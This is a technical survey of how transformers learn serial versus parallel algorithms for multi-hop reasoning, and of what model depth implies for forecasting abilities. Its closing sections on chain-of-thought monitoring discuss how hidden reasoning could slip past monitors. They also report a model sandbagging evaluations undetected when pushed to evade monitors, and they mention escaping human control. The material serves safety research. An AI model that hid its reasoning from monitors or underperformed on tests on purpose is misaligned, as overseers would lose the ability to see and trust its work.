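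The models in earlier sections that learned doubling or something close to it were all also trained on easy examples: short chains, small lookaheads or, for the 100 shuffles, an answer after every step. If training scored only the final order, knowing any 99 of the shuffles would not help predict it, because the missing one could lead to any order. The order after two shuffles depends on only two tokens, and the order after four builds on that. This may be why hiding intermediate states made the shuffles harder to learn.

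Training a model to write out its steps also gives it easy targets. When Abbe and colleagues trained models to write out a walk around the ring before answering, each step depended on only about three tokens, and the models learned the task easily. But models trained on walks of 6 steps failed on walks of 12, unless each new step could use only the question and the step before it. Extra written tokens probably don't help without a training target for each step, and the researchers proved this for the three-ring version.

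### A preference for functions that change little

Another explanation is based on the sensitivity of the function a model has to compute. A function's sensitivity at a given input is the number of tokens that would each alter the output if changed alone. In a string of 101 bits, changing one bit can alter the majority only if the split is 51 to 50, but it always alters the parity.

*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) found that transformers learn less sensitive functions than recurrent networks, even when both fit the training data almost perfectly. The functions became more sensitive as training progressed. Hahn and Rofin (2024) proved in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* that on long inputs a transformer can fit a sensitive function only at a sharp minimum, where a tiny change to the weights greatly increases the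 error.

*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves a similar result about random starting weights. When inputs are long enough, a transformer with such weights almost certainly has some inputs at which changing any single bit leaves the output the same. This rules out even the function that returns the first bit, since changing that bit always changes the answer. The paper predicts that transformers effectively can't learn this function on long inputs.

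This preference helps explain why heuristics tend to come first. Removing one edge can disconnect a graph, but it barely changes how many edges the vertices have, so a rule that counts edges is less sensitive than one that checks connectivity. Noise can make a simple rule permanent. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) describes transformers that settled on a simpler function than the true one when their inputs were noisy. Searching for a path is extremely sensitive to the input. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) points out that in star-shaped graphs, changing only the goal token changes the entire output.

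But sensitivity can't predict which algorithm a model will use for a given function, because algorithms that give the same answers are equally sensitive. Serial lookup and pointer doubling are one such pair, and the Clock and the Pizza are another. The preference for low sensitivity also isn't absolute. Transformers learned to track the order produced by 100 shuffles, even though changing any one shuffle always changes the final order, which makes the task about as sensitive as a task can be.

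*ALTA* (2024) introduces a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights, and uses it to compare two programs for parity. One goes through the bits in order and needs 7 rules. The other adds up the bits and checks whether the sum is odd, which takes 31 rules but fewer layers. The trained transformers, which used the same weights in every layer, behaved more like the second program. This directly supports the idea that the number of rounds matters more than the length of the program. There is a simpler explanation, though. Attention starts out nearly uniform, and uniform attention already computes the average of the bits, so adding them up may just be the solution closest to where training begins.

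### When a parallel algorithm is a good guess

A parallel algorithm is a reasonable prediction if the serial solution has too many steps to fit in the model's layers. Otherwise, models have usually learned the serial solution or something close to it.

The training data should also contain easier cases whose answers are intermediate steps toward the harder ones. Without them, a transformer may learn nothing, even if the algorithm fits its layers well. One can check the data before training by finding the smallest number of tokens that together give any information about the answer. The check starts with the easiest examples and is repeated at each harder level, assuming the model has already learned the level below.

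A parallel algorithm is a better guess for what a transformer will learn when no heuristic does well on the training data and the algorithm's rounds suit the architecture. On random graphs, for example, counting edges is a heuristic that does well. Pointer doubling is a worse guess for a model with a causal mask, or with attention that can't depend on content, even if the model can provably express it.

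It is much harder to know whether some other solution fits into the same number of layers. A scan was a fairly safe prediction for shuffles of five objects because complexity theory makes a fixed-depth algorithm unlikely, but most tasks have no such result. A list of known parallel algorithms would not have included the Pizza algorithm or navigation by distances between edges, because nobody had described either until researchers found them in trained models.

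## Hidden multi-step reasoning in looped and pretrained language models

In most of the chain-following experiments, models learned a serial solution when they had enough layers for one. Some newer designs can run the same layers again when they need more steps, so they might never need a parallel algorithm. Large language models raise a different problem, because many of the facts they combine are in their weights and not in the prompt.

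### About two hops per loop

In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) trained looped transformers on a made-up world of 200 entities and 10 relations. Each relation maps every entity to exactly one entity, and no two entities to the same one. The models had to memorise all 2,000 facts. A question names one entity and a series of relations, like "Ann's neighbour's friend's boss", and the model has to give the final entity without writing out the intermediate steps.

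The repeated block had four layers. Training started with two-hop questions and added a hop each time the model answered 95% of new questions correctly. With one pass through the block, models learned two or three hops. They reached 13 hops with six loops and 16 hops with seven or eight.

Capacity therefore grew by about two hops per loop, or one hop for every two layers. If every loop had doubled the distance, six loops would have covered at least 64 hops, more than the longest questions prepared for the experiment. This growth rate is the main evidence that these models work serially, because Kohli and colleagues traced the intermediate answers only in models trained on two hops.

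The models could also answer questions with more hops than those they had trained on, but only with extra loops. A model trained with eight loops on questions of up to 12 hops reached 19 hops when it ran for more loops. A model trained with six loops on the same questions reached 14. Too many loops made the answers worse, which Kohli and colleagues call overthinking. As the number of loops increased, the right answer's lead over its strongest competitor rose to a peak and then shrank, and the peak was lower for questions with more hops.

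One model needed more than 1.3 million training steps to learn questions of up to four hops, but very few more to learn questions of up to 19. Finding the rule was apparently the slow part, and the model could then repeat it.

In an earlier version of the experiment, a heuristic made models appear to follow far more than one hop per layer, as if they had learned a parallel algorithm. Models trained on up to 40 hops did well at 80 with only four loops, which would be five hops per layer. But several entities in that version could share the same boss or friend, so chains from different starting points tended to merge, and the last few relations almost determined the answer. Activation patching on a 60-hop question confirmed that the model used mainly those last relations.

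### Why parallel methods don't suit facts in weights

When a list is in the prompt, every entry has its own position, and doubling replaces the pointer stored there with a longer one. Facts in the weights have no positions, and the weights don't change while the model answers, so longer pointers would have to be in the weights already, as composed relations. For example, a model that knew everyone's paternal grandfather could follow four steps from son to father in two lookups. But few composed relations have a name like "grandfather", and training text rarely states the others as facts.

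A scan would instead merge neighbouring relations in the question before the model computes which entity they apply to. This treats the task as state tracking, with the current entity as the state and each relation as a change to it. The difficulty is the size of the merged relations. A lamp command is a table with two entries, but a merged relation in Kohli and colleagues' world has 200. Specifying an arbitrary one takes about 1,245 bits, and each merge would have to combine two of them. A serial solution only has to store the current entity, which is one of 200.

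Even someone who generally believes the parallel-algorithm prediction should expect a serial solution here, because although the doubling algorithm exists in theory, its intermediate results are too large or aren't stored anywhere.

### Searching a graph in the prompt

Doubling is more plausible when the facts are in the prompt, but Chen (2026), in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, found that a model needed one loop per edge. The model looped a single layer to decide whether a path leads from one vertex of a graph to another. After training on paths of up to five edges, it made no errors on paths of up to eight edges but did no better than guessing at ten. Its accuracy also fell to chance when it had one loop fewer than the number of edges.

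Chen's mask lets each vertex attend only to its neighbours in the graph, so information can travel at most one edge per loop. Because this design allows only a serial algorithm, the result isn't evidence that the model would learn one if a parallel algorithm were also possible.

Chen also tested a version without this mask, in which the model reads shuffled sentences about family relations and has to say whether another relation follows from them. On chains of five relations, accuracy rose from 69.8% after one loop to 81.7% after twelve. A single layer can't follow five links in one pass, so the model must have got some answers right by a heuristic. On chains of nine, accuracy was close to chance even with 20 loops. If the model had doubled the number of links it covered with each loop, it would have needed only about four loops for nine links, plus any needed to read the sentences.

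*Not All Thinking Is Created Equal* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) studied latent reasoning, in which a model feeds its output vector back in as the next input instead of turning it into a word. The paper's four-layer models read a graph written as sentences of the form "A is B", took six such steps, and then chose which of two candidates the starting vertex leads to. Cheng and Zhang trained the models on paths of three to six hops and tested them on paths of seven to twelve.

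On the longer paths, the latent-reasoning models did better than otherwise identical models that answered directly or wrote out the path. The direct model relied on the number of edges leading into each candidate, and the model that wrote out the path used similar counts to choose its first step.

Cheng and Zhang then examined a version that had to answer from the six vectors alone. They switched two edges at a chosen distance from the start so that the other candidate became the right answer. Then they copied one step's vector from the changed run into the original run. Copying an early vector could change the answer when the switched edges were near the start, but only later vectors changed it when the edges were distant, so the search spreads outward from the start.

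They also narrowed the repeated computation down to eight of its 20 attention heads and feed-forward networks. On their own, these eight agreed with the full model on 90.9% of the longer problems, compared with 55.8% for eight chosen at random. One head matches the vertices reached so far with the first name in each sentence and fetches the second name, and a feed-forward network helps add the result to the next vector. The computation searches forward along all branches at once, extending paths one edge at a time rather than joining long ones.

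The search covers more than one hop per step, since six steps were enough for paths of up to twelve hops. Cheng and Zhang didn't test whether the distance grows steadily or doubles with each step. Doubling is unlikely because the model processes the prompt once and then keeps the results fixed, so the positions that hold the edges can't lengthen their pointers during the six steps. Each step can add only as much distance as those pointers already cover, unless the thinking vectors store long pointers for many other vertices.

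### Whether spare steps explain the serial solutions

These studies are weak evidence that training doesn't favor a parallel algorithm when a model has plenty of steps, because something else in each study made doubling difficult or impossible.

Some evidence suggests that models don't learn a parallel method. When Kohli and colleagues allowed only a few loops, the models stopped at fewer hops instead of switching to one. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025) found much the same in ordinary transformers trained on two to four hops. The number of layers needed grew linearly with the number of hops, and the training data needed grew exponentially. Training on easier questions first reduced the data needed but didn't remove the problem.

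Yang, Huang and colleagues' looped transformer also used a parallel method. It tripled its reach in each loop, although the chains it was trained on needed only one of its three loops. The form of the computation therefore seems to matter at least as much as the number of steps.

The test proposed earlier for four-hop chains could also isolate the effect of spare steps here. Unmasked looped transformers would train on 16-hop lists in the prompt, some looping one layer six times and others looping it twenty times.

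### Learning every fact twice

In an ordinary transformer, even a serial solution can fail when facts are stored in the weights, because each layer has its own weights. Kohli and colleagues give the example of finding the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". Early layers find John Lennon, and later layers then have to find Yoko Ono. They can't do this if only the early layers store whom Lennon married.

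Johnston and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, tested this by measuring how much information models of different sizes could hold. They invented people with 17 relations to one another, such as mother and boss, and trained small transformers on one-hop and two-hop questions about them. Earlier work had found that a transformer can store about two bits of factual information per weight. The size of model needed should therefore depend on how it answers. For 10,000 people, counting only the 17 relations, the sizes would be:

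| How the model answers two-hop questions | Entries stored | Bits | Weights needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores each fact once and uses it for either hop | 170,000 | 2.3 million | 1.1 million |
| Stores each fact twice, once for each hop | 340,000 | 4.5 million | 2.3 million |
| Stores every two-hop answer separately | 2.9 million | 38 million | 19 million |

The measurements fitted the second row best, but moved towards the first row when the models wrote out the intermediate answer. The fit was rough, and even on one-hop questions the models stored only about 1.6 bits per weight.

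The models' failures are more convincing evidence. Johnston and Belrose removed certain facts from one hop of the two-hop training questions but still taught those facts through one-hop questions. Without chain of thought, the models never successfully used such a fact in the hop it had been removed from. They could answer a new two-hop question only if they had seen its first fact used as a first hop and its second fact used as a second hop.

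The third row lists the composed relations that a model would need for doubling, where one lookup covers two hops. Covering four hops in one lookup would require 17⁴ = 83,521 combinations of relations for each person. When there were only four relations, some very small models did match the third row. They memorised two-hop answers one by one, filled their capacity, and never learned to combine facts.

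Looping avoids the second copy because each pass uses the same weights. In another experiment, Kohli and colleagues taught models 40,000 facts but left 5% of them out of all the two-hop training questions. A four-layer block that ran twice learned to combine the left-out facts with one another. An ordinary eight-layer transformer, with the same depth, never did, however long it trained. It found the intermediate answer only around the seventh layer, and the remaining layers didn't hold the second fact.

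Pretrained models have a similar weakness. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models learned invented facts in further training and recalled each one perfectly, but combined them no better than chance. The paper also found that models could combine two facts if both appeared in the same prompt or training document, or if one was a real fact from pretraining. Perhaps pretraining repeats real facts in enough different contexts to store them in several layers.

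### Two hops inside pretrained models

In 2024, Sohee Yang et al. and Biran et al. looked for two-hop reasoning in pretrained language models and found that models could resolve the first hop in early layers and the second in later ones, as a serial solution would. *Turbo Connection* (Tang and Lu, 2026) describes a further experiment in which Biran et al. corrected some wrong answers by copying activations from a later layer back into an earlier one. In those cases, the model had probably found the intermediate answer too late to use the second fact, which was held in earlier layers.

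Tang and Lu built this idea into pretrained models by connecting later layers at one token to earlier layers at a following token. This lets the model take more sequential steps as the text gets longer. They trained a 1.7-billion-weight Qwen 3 model to tell whether a string of up to 70 digits contains an odd number of 1s. The standard model got 53.78% right, close to guessing, and the modified one got 100%.

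Tang and Lu take this as evidence that the standard model lacked depth. But a scan of 70 digits needs only seven rounds, which fit easily into the model's layers, and counting needs even fewer. The standard model probably had enough depth for a parallel solution but didn't learn one in training, while the new connections made a serial solution easy to learn. Two Llama models reached about 90% without the connections, so the difficulty also depends on the model.

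### How many hops current models manage

Ryan Greenblatt's January 2026 post *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* measured hidden multi-step reasoning with questions such as "Which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died?" The models had to answer immediately, without writing out intermediate steps.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
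| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Every model tested was at or near chance on four hops. The models did better at adding up several separately recalled facts than at following a chain with the same number of hops, as one would expect if they can look up independent facts in the same layers but have to look up chained facts in order.

The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro were measured with filler text, a count from 1 to 300 that Greenblatt added after each question. Without the filler, Gemini's scores fell to 46% and 18%. In an earlier post, *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on competition mathematics from 45% to 51%.

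Filler adds positions but no layers, so the models must be using some parallel computation. They might make the same lookup at several positions, or look up the second fact for several possible intermediate answers at once. Doubling is unlikely, because it saves almost no sequential steps on two or three hops and would still need relations already composed in the weights.

Putting the facts in the prompt made a much larger difference. Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 a table of all the possible answers for each hop, and repeated the question and the tables. It then answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions correctly, and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. The model had the same number of layers as before, so limited depth can't explain why it was near chance on four-hop questions when it had to recall the facts from memory. But the tables also remove the need to recall obscure facts, so the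 comparison doesn't isolate how much storing facts in several layers hurts performance.

The latest results are considerably higher. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, a post from September 2026, compared two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, on 24 handwritten prompts. To answer one of them, a model must identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in the surname, and name the element with that atomic number. Longer versions describe Belgrade by its place on the Danube, then the Danube by the city of Ulm, and finally Ulm as Einstein's birthplace.

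| Starting point | Steps to the answer | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| The Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| Albert Einstein | 6 | 20% | 0% |

Each score comes from 20 or 50 attempts at one question, so small differences between scores mean little. The post puts Astra's limit at roughly four to five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol's at two to three. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, which used 37 benchmarks, also found much higher scores on tasks that need several steps in a row, including multi-hop lookup.

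Astra may be a looped transformer. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) covers reports that it uses "recurrent depth", another name for looping. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the depth of current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, according to *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链* from the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻.

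If that is right, extra depth alone is unlikely to explain the improvement. In Kohli and colleagues' experiments, one hop took about two layers, so even GPT-4 should have had enough layers for far more than two hops. The post on Astra suggests that looping helps because the model gets several chances to retrieve facts stored in early layers. Kohli and colleagues compared two models of equal depth and found that only the looped one could use its facts in either hop, which supports this explanation. It is still a guess for Astra, whose better scores could also come from more reliable recall.

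### Pointer doubling in large language models

No one appears to have found pointer doubling in a large pretrained language model, but little work has looked for it. Most studies of hidden multi-step reasoning test models on facts stored in their weights, where doubling would be least useful. Cheng and Zhang leave open whether their findings extend to large pretrained models. It is unclear how much step-by-step reasoning even looped language models do. Kohli and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found little evidence of it in Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion weights.

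A better test would use a long chain in the prompt. Researchers could list several hundred links, ordered so that each pointer leads to an earlier entry and the causal mask doesn't block it. They would then ask the model for the item 200 hops from the start, without letting it write out intermediate steps. A model with 100 layers, counting repeated ones, can't reach that item by following one link per layer. If it answered reliably on random lists, the patching tests proposed for the small models would show whether it had stored longer pointers.

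## Using depth to anticipate capabilities

Designers choose the number of layers before training starts, so a forecast based on depth can come before the model exists. Making one takes four steps:

1. Choose a task with a single measure of size, n, such as the number of hops in a chain. Generate the examples at random, so that heuristics do badly on them.
2. List the known algorithms for the task and count the rounds, R(n), that each one needs.
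3. Convert rounds into layers. If setup takes a layers and each round takes c layers, a model with L layers can handle any n for which a + c · R(n) ≤ L.
4. Write down in advance which results would count against the forecast.

On the k-hop task of Sanford and colleagues, pointer doubling has a = 2, c = 1 and R(n) = log₂ n, rounded up. Serial lookup has a = 1, c = 1 and R(n) = n. Their experiment stopped at six layers and 16 hops. A seven-layer model would be predicted to handle up to 32 hops if it used pointer doubling, and up to 6 if it used serial lookup.

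The test would need longer strings than theirs. An alphabet of 26 letters makes it harder to work out hops from a few nearby letters, but 32 hops would then lead back about 800 places on average, so each string would need more than a thousand letters.

The fourth step matters because a failure is easy to explain away. If the model reached only 20 hops, someone could reply that it needed more training. The forecaster should therefore fix the number of examples and training runs beforehand and agree to judge the forecast by the best run. A capacity well above 32 would also count against the forecast, since the model would have to be using a heuristic or a faster method. If the model reached 32 hops but patching found no long pointers, the forecast would be right about the capacity but wrong about the mechanism.

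### A forecast for 100 layers

For a model of roughly the depth of a large language model, the candidate algorithms give wildly different answers.

| How the model follows the chain | Layers for n hops | Limit with 100 layers |
|---|---|---|
| One hop per layer | n + 1 | 99 hops |
| One hop per two layers, as in Kohli and colleagues' looped models | about 2n | about 50 hops |
| Pointer doubling | log₂ n + 2 | 2⁹⁸, or about 3 × 10²⁹ hops |

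No prompt could hold a chain of 3 × 10²⁹ links. A million-token prompt holds at most a million links, which a model can follow in 22 layers by doubling. If models learn doubling, any deeper model should be able to follow every chain that fits in its prompt.

Models perform far below all three limits in practice. Subramani tested two OpenAI models in September 2026 and puts GPT-6 Astra at roughly four to five hops and GPT-5.6 Sol at two to three, but warns that the hop labels in the post's charts may be too low by one. Those questions use facts stored in the weights, where doubling helps little. Tests with the facts in the prompt have only gone up to about four hops, so they don't come near the limits either.

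Capacity therefore sets only an upper limit on what a model will do. The clearest evidence is that models perform very differently on questions that need the same number of hops. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues asked models to fill in, for example, the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. They left out questions whose starting name and answer might have appeared together in the training text. The best models combined the two facts in 80% of cases when the intermediate answer was a country, but in only 5% when it was a year, as in the example. Both kinds of question take two hops, so a forecast based on the number of layers would be the same for each.

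Even the limit that depth sets on a capability depends on the algorithm. A 100-layer model that reliably followed 200 random links in its prompt would exceed the limit for serial lookup, but not the limit for doubling. Only an impossibility theorem gives a limit that holds for every algorithm, and most of these theorems don't determine the exact number.

### Predicting failures from a learned algorithm

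One study worked in the opposite order. It first determined what a model had learned and then predicted where it would fail. Zhang, Tigges and colleagues (2023), in *Can Transformers Learn to Solve Problems Recursively?*, trained small transformers to add one to a binary number, using only input-output examples. Adding one to 1011 gives 1100. The 1s at the end become 0s, the last 0 becomes a 1, and the digits before it stay the same. A programmer could define this recursively, by handling one digit and applying the same function to the rest.

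To see how a model solved the task, the researchers intervened while it was writing its answer. When they changed digits it had already written, it could still complete the rest correctly. Changing the position encoding of the digit before the final 0s affected when it started writing the 0s. The model had apparently learned to calculate the length of the answer and where to stop copying. It copied the digits up to that place, wrote a 1, and filled the remaining places with 0s.

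Zhang and colleagues used this reconstruction to correctly predict up to 91% of the failures. Such predictions are more specific than any that could be made from the number of layers, and more useful to someone relying on the model. But the method required examining the internals of a trained model, and it worked for one simple function. Models trained with a different learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, seemed to learn different algorithms, so the predictions might not apply to them. On a harder task, listing the contents of a tree in order, a model could learn a single step of the procedure, while another with the same setup failed to learn the whole procedure.

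### The record so far

The table lists the main predictions from the experiments described so far and which of the three claims (capacity, mechanism or timing) each one tested. "Before" means the algorithm was published before the experiment, so someone could have made the prediction in advance. "Same paper" means the theory and the test appeared together.

| Prediction | Tested by | Claim | Made | Result |
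|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each added layer doubles the hops a model can follow in its prompt | Sanford and colleagues | capacity | same paper | held from four to six layers |
| Models follow short chains by doubling | Guo and colleagues, Wu and colleagues | mechanism | before | failed, mostly serial |
| Models track five shuffled objects with a scan | Li and colleagues | mechanism | before | held, but the exact scan is unclear |
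| Models track three shuffled objects by counting, which takes the fewest rounds | Li and colleagues | mechanism | before | failed, they used a scan |
| Models search graphs by merging paths | Saparov and colleagues | mechanism | same paper | held on almost all inputs, with smaller merges than expected |
| L layers connect vertices up to 3ᴸ steps apart | Ye and colleagues | capacity | same paper | held for two and three layers |
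| Training within that limit produces path-following | Ye and colleagues | mechanism | same paper | held for one and two layers |
| Each loop doubles the hops through memorised facts | Kohli and colleagues | capacity | before | failed, about two hops per loop |
| A graph network learns the Bellman–Ford algorithm | He and colleagues | mechanism | before | held |
| Vectors need more numbers than the graph has edges | Cohen and colleagues | capacity (width) | after looking inside a model | held |
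| Early errors show which kind of scan a model will learn | Li and colleagues | timing | during training | held |
| A model will fail on particular binary numbers | Zhang and colleagues | none of the three | after looking inside the model | up to 91% of failures predicted |

All four predictions published in the same paper as their test were correct, while three of the five marked "before" failed. Researchers tend to publish a theory alongside an experiment that fits it, so the first group probably makes the method look better than it is. Nobody appears to have published any of the twelve as a forecast before training the models and stated what result would count as a failure.

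The likely explanations for the failures, such as spare layers and facts stored in the weights, were proposed after the results were known, so they need new tests.

### Other ways to anticipate an ability

The most common alternative is to plot an ability against model size, computing power or release date and extend the curve. One such curve tracks the length of the tasks models can complete without writing out their reasoning, measured by how long the tasks take humans. According to Subramani, this length had doubled about once a year, and earlier models had reached two to three minutes. Early estimates for GPT-6 Astra were around 30 minutes, which is more than three doublings at once.

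Subramani first suspected that Astra had seen the test problems in training, but then found a large improvement on newly written questions too. Layer count wouldn't have predicted the jump either, since OpenAI says Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Thirty minutes of human work also doesn't correspond to any fixed number of dependent steps, because Astra still fails some chained questions that a person who knew the facts could answer in under two minutes.

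Curves can reveal requirements that don't depend on depth. For memorised facts, Yao and colleagues found that the training data needed grew much faster with each hop than the number of layers needed, so training data may limit a model long before depth does.

Another method is to fine-tune a smaller model on the task. If it learns quickly, a larger model may soon show the ability without fine-tuning. Unlike a theorem about expressibility, this tests what gradient descent can find. But fine-tuning may create the ability instead of revealing it, and a failure can also mislead. For example, the failures to combine invented facts in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* were a poor guide to how well newer models combine real ones.

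Evidence from early in training is more direct because it comes from the model itself. Li and colleagues knew which early errors to look for because they had already worked out which ones each candidate algorithm would produce. So parallel algorithm design may be more useful for deciding what to measure in a small or half-trained model than for forecasting without such a model.

No combination of these methods yet makes large training runs predictable. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) describes OpenAI's largest runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company, even though it works hard to make testable predictions.

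### Limits on unwritten reasoning

Good limits on depth are particularly useful to safety researchers. Companies use automated monitors to read a model's chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour, but these monitors can't read what happens inside the layers. In a standard transformer, information can get from a later layer back to an earlier one only through a written token, so a computation with more dependent steps than the layers allow must pass through the text.

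*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, Google DeepMind, 2026) makes this argument quantitative. It defines a model's opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation the model can do without passing through a step that people can interpret. The researchers calculate it by breaking the network into operations on at most two numbers and counting the operations along the longest path. Adding four numbers takes two steps, one to add two pairs in parallel and one to add their sums. A tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output has a depth of 9.

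For Google's Gemma 3 models, the depth is at most 4,490 steps for the smallest version and 11,662 for the one with 27 billion weights. Doubling the input length adds only 20 steps to the larger figure. These are upper bounds because another arrangement of the computation might produce the same outputs in fewer steps.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a simple approximation for a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of d numbers and a context of S tokens:

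depth ≈ L · (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17),

with both logarithms rounded up. For 100 layers, vectors of 16,384 numbers and a million tokens, this comes to about 9,300. That sounds like a lot of hidden reasoning, but each layer uses 93 of those steps, mostly to add up long lists of numbers. In terms of lookups it is still only 100 in a row. The two papers allow different elementary operations, so this figure isn't comparable with the ones for Gemma.

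The main contribution of Sheffield and colleagues, most of whom work at the safety organisation Redwood Research, is a rule for which steps count as interpretable. A written token counts if the model first learned to produce such tokens by imitating material people can understand, and if nobody has since added new kinds of output or retrained the model to use the tokens as a code for something else. Tokens still count if ordinary further training makes the text garbled. The rule lets developers calculate the depth before training, but because garbled text can count as interpretable, a low depth doesn't guarantee a readable chain of thought.

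| Design | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | one pass through the layers |
| Transformer that loops all its layers k times | k passes |
| Latent reasoning, which feeds vectors back in place of words, for 1,000 steps | 1,000 passes |
| Unreadable memory that the model keeps rewriting | no fixed limit |

Parallel algorithms also affect the depth calculation. Recurrent designs such as Mamba update a hidden state one token at a time, but a parallel scan can compute the same states for a million tokens in about 20 rounds instead of a million dependent steps. Sheffield and colleagues therefore count Mamba as only moderately deeper than a comparable transformer.

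### The case that these limits reassure

The limit comes from the architecture, so training can't raise it. It has also grown slowly. Sheffield and colleagues found no open-weight reasoning model with a depth above 17,000, and they expect slow growth to continue even if standard transformers become many orders of magnitude larger. But latent reasoning could increase depth a thousandfold with a single design change. Researchers can use depth to distinguish these two cases before training a model.

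Complexity theory gives some support to the idea that hard tasks need the extra steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that, under widely believed conjectures, no shallow circuit of practical size can plan well in every situation where actions have uncertain results. If so, a model that must do a lot of such planning should have to write some of it down.

### The case that doubling weakens them

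The number of steps a person would write out doesn't reliably indicate how many rounds a task needs. Following a million links one at a time takes a million steps, but doubling does it in 22 layers. A monitor's designers therefore can't conclude from a long written solution that the model had to write it out. They would need to know that no fast parallel algorithm exists, which theorists can seldom prove. Developers can also train a model to do several of its written steps in a single pass, and Sheffield and colleagues note that this leaves the measured depth unchanged.

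It is less clear how much this matters in practice, since nobody appears to have found pointer doubling in a large language model. A model would most plausibly use it on a long prompt. For example, an agent working on a large program may have thousands of references between files in its context, each with its own position.

A bigger weakness is that models have so far used only a small part of their depth. If a model with about 100 layers manages three hops, it could become much better at hidden reasoning without extra layers. GPT-6 Astra may be an example. In Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt called it extremely concerning that the model seemed able to solve hard competition mathematics without writing out its reasoning. Reports that Astra loops its layers added to the alarm, although according to Fortune (2026), looping is attractive because it takes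 less computing power per prompt.

Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, argues that looping adds hidden computation just as ordinary layers do, and doesn't by itself suppress visible reasoning. A model that runs 60 layers twice is about as deep as one with 120 layers. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could still be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's best earlier models, because those may have been no deeper than GPT-4, or even somewhat shallower. That would roughly fit the rise from two or three hops to four or five if Astra and the earlier models both work serially, but all these numbers are approximate.

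Some harmful behaviour also needs very little depth. Subramani guesses that simple sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) takes zero to three hops, while escaping human control would take many. If so, current models already have enough hidden reasoning for simple sandbagging, with or without doubling. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a result consistent with this, that Astra could underperform on evaluations without detection when testers pushed it to evade its monitors. OpenAI found no sign of secret messages in the chain of thought and concluded that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

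Depth limits are therefore most reassuring about long hidden plans, provided that the planning has no fast parallel algorithm. They offer almost no protection against a short deception, so developers have to test monitoring directly, as OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) proposes. In one type of test, experimenters change something in the prompt and check whether a monitor can detect the change from the model's written reasoning.

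Direct tests can also detect problems unrelated to depth. Pachocki writes that OpenAI is becoming less able to rely on monitoring, partly because models have become much smarter without writing anything out. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, he writes, and this reasoning increasingly mixes with messages and tool use that the company has to supervise in training. These last two changes could make a chain of thought less informative even in a model with very few layers.
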